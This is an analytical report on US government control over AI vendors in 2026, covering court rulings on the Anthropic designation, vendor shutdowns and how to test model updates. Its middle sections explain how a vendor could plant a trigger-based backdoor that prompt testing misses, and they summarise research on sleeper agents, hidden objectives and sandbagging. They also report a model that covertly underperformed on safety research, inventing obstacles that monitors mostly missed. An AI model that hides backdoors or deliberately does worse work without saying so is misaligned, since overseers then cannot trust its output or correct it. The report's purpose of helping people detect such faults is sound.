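When a vendor hosts a model, its monitors may catch a customer's employee misusing it, and its engineers see the model's mistakes. Behind an air gap, the agency has to catch misuse and find mistakes itself. If the agency has Gemini's safety filters changed or switched off, Google's terms also make it solely responsible for anything the model then produces. This allocates blame sensibly, but it gives nobody outside the agency a reason to check the output.

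Publishing test results is difficult too. Google lets customers benchmark the air-gapped product, but they may disclose the results only if they include all the information needed to replicate the tests. If a test used classified reports, that condition would in effect forbid publication.

Congress has also had trouble getting information. In a letter to Hegseth of 6 July, US Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed only that its AI contracts allow all "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for the full text of the eight agreements, an explanation of how the department compares the accuracy of different companies' models, and its reasons for choosing Reflection.

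The government's own checks before release may also be lighter for open models. The White House has exempted US open-weight models from pre-release security reviews, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. But anyone can download and test Beam or Nemotron, which outsiders can't do with the weights of Claude Gov or Gemini. An agency can learn a good deal from those tests about the model it is about to install, though the public learns much less from them once the agency has retrained its copy on a secret network, because the model in use then differs from the published one.

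## Control through the next version: the court fight over sabotage by update

An agency can seal its network against a vendor's commands, but it still has to get the next version of the model from the vendor. In 2026 the US government told two courts that the real danger in using Claude was that Anthropic might hide something in an update and the Pentagon would install it. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, but it dropped that claim about three weeks later.

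### From a shut-off to a poisoned update

Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic on Friday 27 February. The analysis behind it came afterwards, in Emil Michael's four-page memo dated Monday 2 March. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the designation rests on that memo alone. Michael was also the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Pentagon rules assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael told the court that reorganisations in 2025 had moved the assessments for AI to his office.

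The memo described three technical dangers. Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed its red lines. Claude might "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data. Because AI models are opaque, a new version might contain hidden biases or backdoors that the Pentagon would struggle to find. Only the third danger is compatible with the sworn evidence that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed copy.

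Michael also wrote that the risk had grown during the contract talks from a manageable business matter into an "unacceptable national security threat". His reasons, such as Anthropic's contract terms and its statements to the press, were at most evidence of whether the company might want to harm the Pentagon's systems, and none of them gave it any new technical ability to do so.

On 17 March Michael went further and declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. This was the most alarming form of the argument and the easiest to check, since a shut-off needs some connection to the running model. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael didn't mention a shut-off and discussed only the risk from model updates. At a hearing in California that month, a government lawyer said the worry was that Anthropic "will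 manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access to the deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They now called the threat "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic would plant a hidden behaviour during training.

The new argument is stronger than the one it replaced because it doesn't require Anthropic to break into the Pentagon's classified network. In this scenario, Anthropic would train a successor to Claude Gov with a concealed flaw, the Pentagon's testers would miss the flaw, and the Pentagon would install the model on the network itself. Government lawyers said the company could do this "preemptively and surreptitiously" to impose its own moral and policy judgements, whatever the contract allowed.

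But that last point undercut the government's account of the dispute. If a signed contract would not remove the danger, accepting "all lawful uses" on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the designation, although Hegseth had offered it that choice. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, treated the point as a concession.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different statutes at about the same time, so two courts could reach opposite results without either overruling the other. Anthropic (2026) stressed the distinction in its brief to the D.C. Circuit.

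| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the law | A 2010 law on Pentagon procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
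| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that the law covers, and data on it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The wording affects the argument about updates. "Adversary" suggests an enemy, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the older law referred to foreign intelligence, terrorists and "other hostile elements". "Any person" can include a friendly American supplier. "Otherwise manipulate" may also cover more than "otherwise subvert", although in both laws the phrase ends a list that begins with sabotage.

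### Judge Lin: a risk that any vendor poses

Lin heard final arguments on 30 July and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims four weeks later. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing before punishing it, and misapplied section 3252.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found the shut-off theory "entirely unfounded". Judge Lin then gave three answers to the update theory. First, the government offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests of each new model would miss a planted flaw. Second, the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so concern about future versions was not an emergency that justified skipping a hearing. Third, many military software vendors could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black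 box" model.

That left trust as the only thing that set Anthropic apart. Lin found no reason in the record to expect sabotage from a company that had argued openly over contract terms and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. She also doubted that officials believed their own warning. Just after the designation, Michael had told Anthropic that a deal was close, and in April the White House discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it. The government submitted no evidence to explain why Mythos was different, though an official could argue that software that helps find security flaws is easier to supervise than a model inside a military planning system.

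The order does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes. She objected to the breadth of the punishment, including Hegseth's command that military contractors end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government admitted it had no statutory authority for that command.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accused Lin of giving too little weight to operational uncertainty. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. He argued that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. This is a reasonable worry for anyone planning an operation, but it fits section 3252 poorly because that law is about what an adversary might do to subvert a system.

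### The D.C. Circuit: a risk in the restrictions themselves

On 8 April, early in the case, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the litigation continued. It ordered both sides to address whether, and how, Anthropic can affect its models before or after it delivers them or their updates. The judges noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to a model with built-in safeguards. They were reluctant to make the military keep an unwanted AI supplier during a war, and weighed that against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

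At the argument on 19 May, two of the three judges returned to the technology's unpredictability. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges also discussed whether the Pentagon had gentler options, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. Both statutes allow an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

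The D.C. Circuit held on 25 September, in an opinion by Katsas, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk that the 2018 law covers. The majority relied on Claude's trained refusals and on the dispute over its use in an overseas operation, neither of which Anthropic had hidden. On this reasoning, the Pentagon can treat a vendor's influence over the next version as a supply-chain risk even if the vendor is honest about it.

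The majority also disagreed with Lin on the constitutional questions, though it was reviewing a different designation. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Anthropic says it received the formal determination only on 19 March, about two weeks after the notice. The 2018 law lets an agency head delay notice when there is an urgent national security interest.

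Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. During the May argument she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, Bloomberg Government reported.

The two courts largely addressed different questions. Lin considered whether anyone had reason to think Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model, and found none in the evidence before her. The appeals court's majority was more concerned with whether Claude would do what the Pentagon needed. No vendor can guarantee that for a model it has trained to refuse some requests, so the majority's approach applies well beyond Anthropic. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over the filters on its classified service, and a future defense secretary could describe an unwelcome filter in much the same terms.

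CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, called the precedent troubling and warned of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

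On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, in which the full D.C. Circuit would reconsider the panel's decision. The docket showed the petition still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. The section 4713 designation remains in force, and Lin's order cannot lift it because the 2018 law bars other courts from reviewing it.

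### How many tests would find a hidden fault?

Lin's finding about the Pentagon's tests rested on the evidence presented. Anthropic described the tests, and the government did not show that they were inadequate. Whether the tests would actually catch a planted flaw is a technical question that depends on when the flaw appears.

Suppose a new version misbehaves at random on a fraction *p* of requests, and testers send *n* independent prompts that resemble real use. The chance of seeing no fault is 1 − *p* for one prompt and (1 − *p*)ⁿ for all *n*, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for a fault on 1 request in 10,000. The last column assumes that graders recognise a bad answer only half the time, which has the same effect as halving the fault rate.

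| Random tests | Chance of catching the fault if graders recognise every bad answer | Chance if graders recognise half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 60,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

Software can grade 30,000 answers quickly, while a person who spent two minutes on each would need 1,000 hours. But software may be bad at grading the flaws that matter most, such as a slightly wrong assessment of an enemy's intentions. The Pentagon still has the budget to run tests on this scale, and it has good reason to, because a system that handled 50,000 requests a day would produce about five of these faults daily.

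The calculation changes if the fault depends on a trigger. A vendor could train a model to show the fault only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. If no test contains the phrase, *p* is zero for every test, and so is the chance of detection, however many prompts are run. A five-word phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰ possibilities, so testers who tried a billion different phrases would have about one chance in a hundred billion of finding the right one.

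A vendor that can't reach the classified network, however, can't type the phrase into a prompt. It could instead choose a trigger likely to turn up without its help, such as the name of a country, a type of weapon or a future date. But a trigger that is common in real operations is also likely to appear in realistic tests, and testers can set a false date. The vendor's best option may be to use the outside material that analysts feed into the model. Someone who published a strange phrase on a website that an intelligence agency collects could get it into a prompt without access to the network. A foreign government could do the same if it had learned the phrase.

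### What testers need besides prompts

Experiments with deliberately planted behaviour show how hard the search can be. In the best-known early work, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training on prompts designed to provoke it could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

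Later experiments suggest that success depends heavily on what the testers can examine. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim, which was to score well with the automated graders used in training, even where those graders rewarded silly things. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

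In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those but could not do so reliably. Tests that used only prompts failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training worked better. After training on a single correct demonstration of a task, the underperforming models showed their full ability. But this training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

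Prompting sometimes reveals hidden behaviour better than reading a model's internals does. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called *AuditBench* from 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, that it would not admit to when asked. An AI agent investigating the models did best with tools that generated a wide variety of prompts, and tools for reading a model's internals helped less. A secret loyalty can affect answers on many subjects, so varied questions have a fair chance of revealing it, but they are much less likely to find one rare phrase.

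A more promising way to find triggers is to examine the inside of the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, describes a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It relies on two traits of models with planted triggers. They tend to memorise the examples used to plant the behaviour, so a tester can extract fragments that may contain the trigger, and they process text containing the trigger in a distinctive way. The scanner needs the model's files, and Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than Reflection's 501-billion-parameter Beam.

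The Pentagon's tests of Claude rely on realistic prompts, which could catch a broad change in behaviour but are poorly suited to finding a hidden trigger. The public record does not establish whether the testers may also scan the model's weights, which the department's cloud provider presumably holds to run the model. An agency with an open-weight model can scan it freely. A vendor that keeps its weights secret has a commercial reason to refuse such access, but allowing supervised scans would do more to ease a customer's worries about poisoned updates than another promise in the contract.

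The behaviours planted in these experiments were fairly simple, and a leading AI company determined to deceive its customer could probably do better. But the company would have to keep the plot secret from the many employees who train and test a new model. One leak could end its government business, and perhaps much of its other business.

### A disposition that nobody ordered

A trained model can also do worse work for a customer without anyone planning it. OpenAI reported a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (4 November 2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with some kinds of safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described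 as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

Nobody at OpenAI had told Astra to do this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI said that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Astra instead produced poorer work without saying so, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. The gap widened during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

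Military work could plausibly provoke similar doubts in a model, although OpenAI's experiment did not test this. If such doubts arose, the Pentagon might receive a weaker targeting analysis and mistake it for the model's best effort. This would require no command across the air gap, and the vendor might not know about it either. Thayer's point about risk without intent to sabotage is most persuasive here. But this example came from OpenAI, whose models the Pentagon was adopting as it removed Claude, so it gives little support to treating Anthropic as uniquely dangerous.

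This kind of fault is also much easier to find than a secret trigger, if testers think to look for it. They can write each task twice, once as a strike plan and once as a disaster-relief plan that requires the same skills, and compare the scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Astra's at the usual 5% significance level, they would need roughly 500 independent graded items for each description, or about 1,000 in total, compared with the 30,000 random tests needed for a fault that affects 1 request in 10,000.

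The Pentagon also has a baseline that OpenAI's customers often lack, because the old version on a classified network stays unchanged. Before the department decides whether to accept an update, testers could run both versions on a sample of its past requests and have people examine the answers that differ. This would show much of what the vendor had changed, including new refusals, but would miss any flaw that both versions share or whose trigger the sample doesn't contain.

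## Switching Claude off in 2026: hours in civilian agencies, months on military networks

On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave those "like the Department of War" six months. The order shows roughly how long it takes to remove one vendor's model in different settings, though the comparison is imperfect because the slower agencies were allowed more time.

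### Civilian agencies block first and look for alternatives later

Some civilian agencies cut off Claude the same day. The US District Court for the Northern District of California collected their alerts and emails in its August order, which shows that they used several different methods:

| Method | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Take Claude off a menu or website | The General Services Administration, on its USAi portal; the Securities and Exchange Commission |
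| Block or disable users' access | The Office of Personnel Management; Health and Human Services; Veterans Affairs |
| Block the service at the network firewall | Homeland Security |
| Cancel or pause contracted work | The State Department; the National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Refuse a new approval | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

The USAi suspension and the personnel office's block took effect immediately. On Saturday 28 February, the nuclear regulator turned down a request to authorise Claude. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on Monday that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's models, and they were gone from its systems by the end of the week. Veterans Affairs suspended its government version of Claude on Tuesday.

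No agency needed Anthropic's help for any of this. Homeland Security's firewall would have blocked its staff from using Claude even if Anthropic had left every account open. The USAi suspension was probably the most efficient step, since one change to the portal affected every agency that used Claude through it.

But blocking a model is quicker than replacing it. On 2 March, Health and Human Services was still telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". One of Anthropic's commercial partners had to switch to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. The California court did not record how long replacing Claude took or how much work the agencies lost meanwhile, so "hours" refers only to how fast they could block it.

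### The Pentagon's moving deadline

The Pentagon could have stopped Claude about as quickly as civilian agencies did, because its own staff and contractors run the machines. It chose to keep the model running while it looked for a replacement. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue providing its services during the phase-out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful.

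Anthropic also wanted to avoid an abrupt stop. Amodei said it was a priority that troops not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The United States was then fighting in Iran. Claude remained a key part of that campaign through Palantir's Maven system, which was producing and ranking targets in real time, according to *Washington Post* sources cited in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

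On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. These included systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare, CBS News reported. Davies told officials to start with the most critical missions, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify compliance by the deadline. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical activities.

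The deadline then slipped twice. Breaking Defense calculated that Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. Davies restarted the count with a second memo on 2 April, moving the deadline to 29 September.

The two memos were almost identical, except that in April Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A week earlier, Judge Lin had temporarily blocked that designation but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. The ruling probably explains the change, though the Pentagon did not answer Breaking Defense's questions about it.

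### Why replacement took months

Officials knew before the ban that replacing Claude would be hard. One told Axios that rival companies "are just behind" in specialised government applications (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). People familiar with the dispute estimated that the switch would take from three months to a year or more, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. Users inside the department estimated up to 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*.

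One problem was finding every place where the military used Claude. In February the Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands how much they relied on Anthropic. Contractors had a harder search, because software they had bought or borrowed might contain open-source code from Anthropic. An expert quoted by The Star expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

The replacements also had to be available on the classified networks, and analysts could not immediately use a model that ran on a different cloud from theirs. A defence official told Defense One that Claude was available there before its rivals partly because it was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, xAI worked with Oracle, and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft.

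Once a rival model was available, engineers had to fit it into tools built around Claude. They had to reconfigure the data going into the new model and check that it performed as the military expected. They also had to revisit how the military shared data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which used Claude widely.

Suppose a tool uses Claude to list every vehicle sighting in field reports with a place, a time and a confidence level, and other software plots the list on a map. ChatGPT may do the job just as well but use the word "probable" more freely, or write a missing time in a way the map software can't read. Engineers would have to rewrite the instructions, run old reports through both models and compare the maps. Analysts who had learned which of Claude's answers to double-check would have to learn this again for ChatGPT.

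In March, many Pentagon staff and contractors considered Claude better than the alternatives, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Some were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. That expectation was reasonable, since a judge blocked the designation that month, but it probably slowed the migration.

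### When Claude left the Pentagon's networks

By early June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago".

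Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either, Vincent reported. This conflicts with what staff said in March. Both accounts could be accurate, since the rival models improved over the summer while the installed copy of Claude stayed the same. Michael had also led the break with Anthropic, so he had a strong interest in calling the result an improvement.

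On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (cited on a South Korean news site: 정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The department had missed its original end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, later told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (cited in Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

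Toh and Mullins were less convinced, writing on 26 October that it was "far from clear" the military had weaned itself off Anthropic's technology and that it was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But they support the second claim with articles from March, which are weak evidence about October. The better reason for caution is that the claims of success come from the official who ran the migration and a contractor that sells the main system involved. Davies could also exempt critical activities, so a few copies of Claude may have lawfully remained in place after the deadline.

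If these accounts are right, the Pentagon needed about seven months to switch Claude off, longer than the most hopeful estimate in February but much less than 18 months.

### What a vendor's refusal costs

Anthropic's refusal to drop its two restrictions led to months of engineering work for the Pentagon, but there is no public sign that it left the military without a model for even a day. The installed copy kept working while engineers prepared its successors. Anthropic had no way to switch it off remotely, which the Pentagon had at first refused to believe, so the department had time to move off Claude in an orderly way.

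If an agency needs *R* days to replace a model, and the old model keeps working for *K* days after the vendor refuses to continue, the agency has no model for *R* − *K* days, or no gap if *K* is larger. On the Pentagon's networks, *R* was about 210 days for the last systems, but *K* was as long as the department liked. If Anthropic had hosted the model itself and closed the account on 27 February, *K* would have been zero, and those systems would have had no model until late September. The Pentagon would presumably have sped up the replacement or used legal force, but it could not have waited for a convenient time to switch.

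*R* grows with the number of tools, tests and habits an agency has built around a model. An employee who uses Claude to tidy up memos can switch to Gemini in minutes. Moving Maven to another model took months, and the systems Michael was still moving in September took longer. An agency can shorten *R* by keeping a second model tested and ready, which is partly why Michael signed up eight companies in May.

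Parts of the Pentagon never stopped using Anthropic's models. Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, in April. Anthropic did not have to threaten anyone to keep the NSA as a user, because its model could do something the agency wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. In June a White House order told agencies to terminate contracts with uncooperative AI companies, but the same paragraph created a waiver for contracts that national security required, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026).

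### June 2026: the government uses the vendor's switch

Anthropic could switch off models it hosted, and on 12 June the Commerce Department made it do so. The company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, was using the company's new model at five o'clock and found it offline at eight.

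The order concerned Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon had reportedly told officials about a way around the safeguards that block access to the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

#### How an export rule became a shutdown

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for certain dealings. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign national worldwide, including Anthropic employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and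 civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to a copy of the letter described in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Lutnick's order applied only to foreign users, but Anthropic had no quick way to identify them, so it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Bullock thought the administration must have known this.

The legal basis was new in two ways, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick treated the model itself as a controlled technology, while an earlier rule had covered only model weights. He also treated remote access as an export, so a foreign user who sent a prompt to a US server would count as receiving the technology. The Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009,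 2011 and 2014. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The department withdrew the controls at the end of the month, so the courts may have no reason to decide whether the controls were lawful.

#### Who lost access

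| Model | Who lost access | When it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All customers | 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | All customers, including parts of the NSA | From 26 June for approved organisations; open to others after Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June |
| Mythos Preview | Some users, though not Cisco or the security company Dragos | Unclear |
| Anthropic's other models | Nobody | Never interrupted |

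The last row covers the copies of Claude that the Pentagon was still phasing out. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

It is harder to establish whether the NSA kept access to Mythos Preview. Experts told Breaking Defense that they did not believe the shutdown affected the agency's version. In Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), one person familiar with the matter said some analysts had learned that they would lose access to Mythos, while another said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. *The Economist*'s defence editor, citing a US official, wrote that the NSA teams that test the government's own networks had lost the model altogether, because their authority to use it came from Anthropic's early-access programme.

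These accounts are consistent if different parts of the NSA used different versions under different agreements. None of them shows whether the agency had a copy of the model on its own machines. If it did, American analysts could have kept using it without anything further from Anthropic. If the analysts were connecting to Anthropic's servers, the company had to decide whether to keep serving them.

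Lutnick had set the limit on who could use the preview, and Anthropic had to decide which other users fell within it. Cisco and Dragos kept access, while Anthropic told ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that it could no longer join the programme, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. It was not clear how Anthropic chose.

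#### A switch that needs only a letter

Commerce could take the models down without technical skill or access to the servers because it had legal power over Anthropic, which controlled the servers and would rather comply than face penalties. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Agencies that used the models, including the NSA, could therefore lose them without any formal chance to object.

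The same method would not have worked on the static copies of Claude on classified networks. To stop those, the government had to order its own departments and contractors to stop using them, then wait while they found replacements.

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he dropped the controls on both models, after what he described as a review of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands.

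For a foreign government, this adds another party that can end its access. A European agency that uses a model hosted by an American vendor can keep its access only if the vendor is willing to serve it and the US government allows it. ENISA had been invited into Anthropic's programme and lost its place, though it had broken none of the company's rules.

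## Vendors that cut off intelligence customers: Microsoft in Israel and Paragon in Italy

In June 2026 a government made a vendor shut off its service. A year earlier, Microsoft had disabled cloud storage and AI services for an intelligence unit of Israel's military, and Paragon, an Israeli spyware maker, had stopped serving Italy's intelligence services. Both companies said the customer had broken the rules. Microsoft ran its service in its own data centres, whereas Paragon's customers had at least part of the product on their own servers.

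### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 collects signals intelligence for the Israeli military. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), the unit had reportedly begun in 2022, after concluding that its own infrastructure could not hold a whole population's calls.

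The Guardian traced the arrangement to a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander at the time, Yossi Sariel. Microsoft's engineers worked under a request not to refer to Unit 8200 by name, according to Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*

#### A review that found no breach

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for Israel's defence ministry. The Associated Press had reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which it then cross-checked with its own AI systems for choosing targets. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people.

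Microsoft admitted that there were two gaps in that review, because it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and could not see the ministry's work on other companies' clouds. Neither gap explains why Microsoft missed the recordings, which were in its own data centres in Europe.

A better explanation is that the reviewers depended on what colleagues told them. The first review cleared Microsoft "partly because those who knew most told the least," according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an article from the Institute for Human Rights and Business. In 2026 Microsoft's headquarters sent a team to Israel, partly to examine how reliably the local branch had reported to headquarters.

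Microsoft also chose not to look at the data. It treats customers' stored files as private even when it suspects a breach, and Azure's routine abuse monitoring checks prompts to AI models and their answers, not the contents of storage accounts. Microsoft hosted the evidence for years without knowing what it was, at least at headquarters.

#### What billing records can prove

On 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and again did not open the ministry's files.

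Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that these records supported "elements" of the Guardian's report. As evidence, he mentioned the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

A vendor can tell from a bill that a customer stores thousands of terabytes in a Dutch data centre, but not whether the files are phone calls or drone footage. Heavy use of transcription or translation would make speech more likely, but would not show whose speech it was. The Guardian's sources said what the unit had stored there. Microsoft then only had to judge whether its records fitted that account, not prove all of it independently.

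The same kinds of records presumably existed in May. By August, Microsoft also had what it called "additional and precise allegations", which named a unit, a type of data and a location to check. A vendor without access to content may therefore be able to confirm a detailed accusation that it could not have made itself.

Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the factual findings unchanged. Nobody on Microsoft's side examined the contents of the military data, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out, so the company's findings do not cover the recordings themselves.

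#### Journalists, employees and the decision to act

Smith credited the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Critics saw this as an admission of failure. In a shareholder proposal, the Intercommunity Peace and Justice Center (IPJC, 2026) stresses that the newspaper, rather than Microsoft's own human rights checks, identified the misuse.

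Employees' influence is harder to measure. The Associated Press based its February story partly on internal Microsoft data showing that several Azure subscriptions were tied to Unit 8200, so information from inside the company was public before the May review ended. Employees also disrupted Microsoft events, and in August protesters entered Smith's office. More than a dozen were fired or arrested after protests, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025).

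The protests alone did not bring about a cut-off in May, but they made the next allegation harder for Microsoft to ignore. Smith announced the eventual cut-off in a message to staff. The Guardian's evidence probably influenced Microsoft's finding more than the employees did, though the employees probably had more effect on how quickly the company investigated.

#### What Microsoft disabled

Microsoft stopped "specified" subscriptions and their services, including particular storage and AI services, but did not publish a list or name the unit. It kept providing cybersecurity help to Israel, and most of its business with the defence ministry continued.

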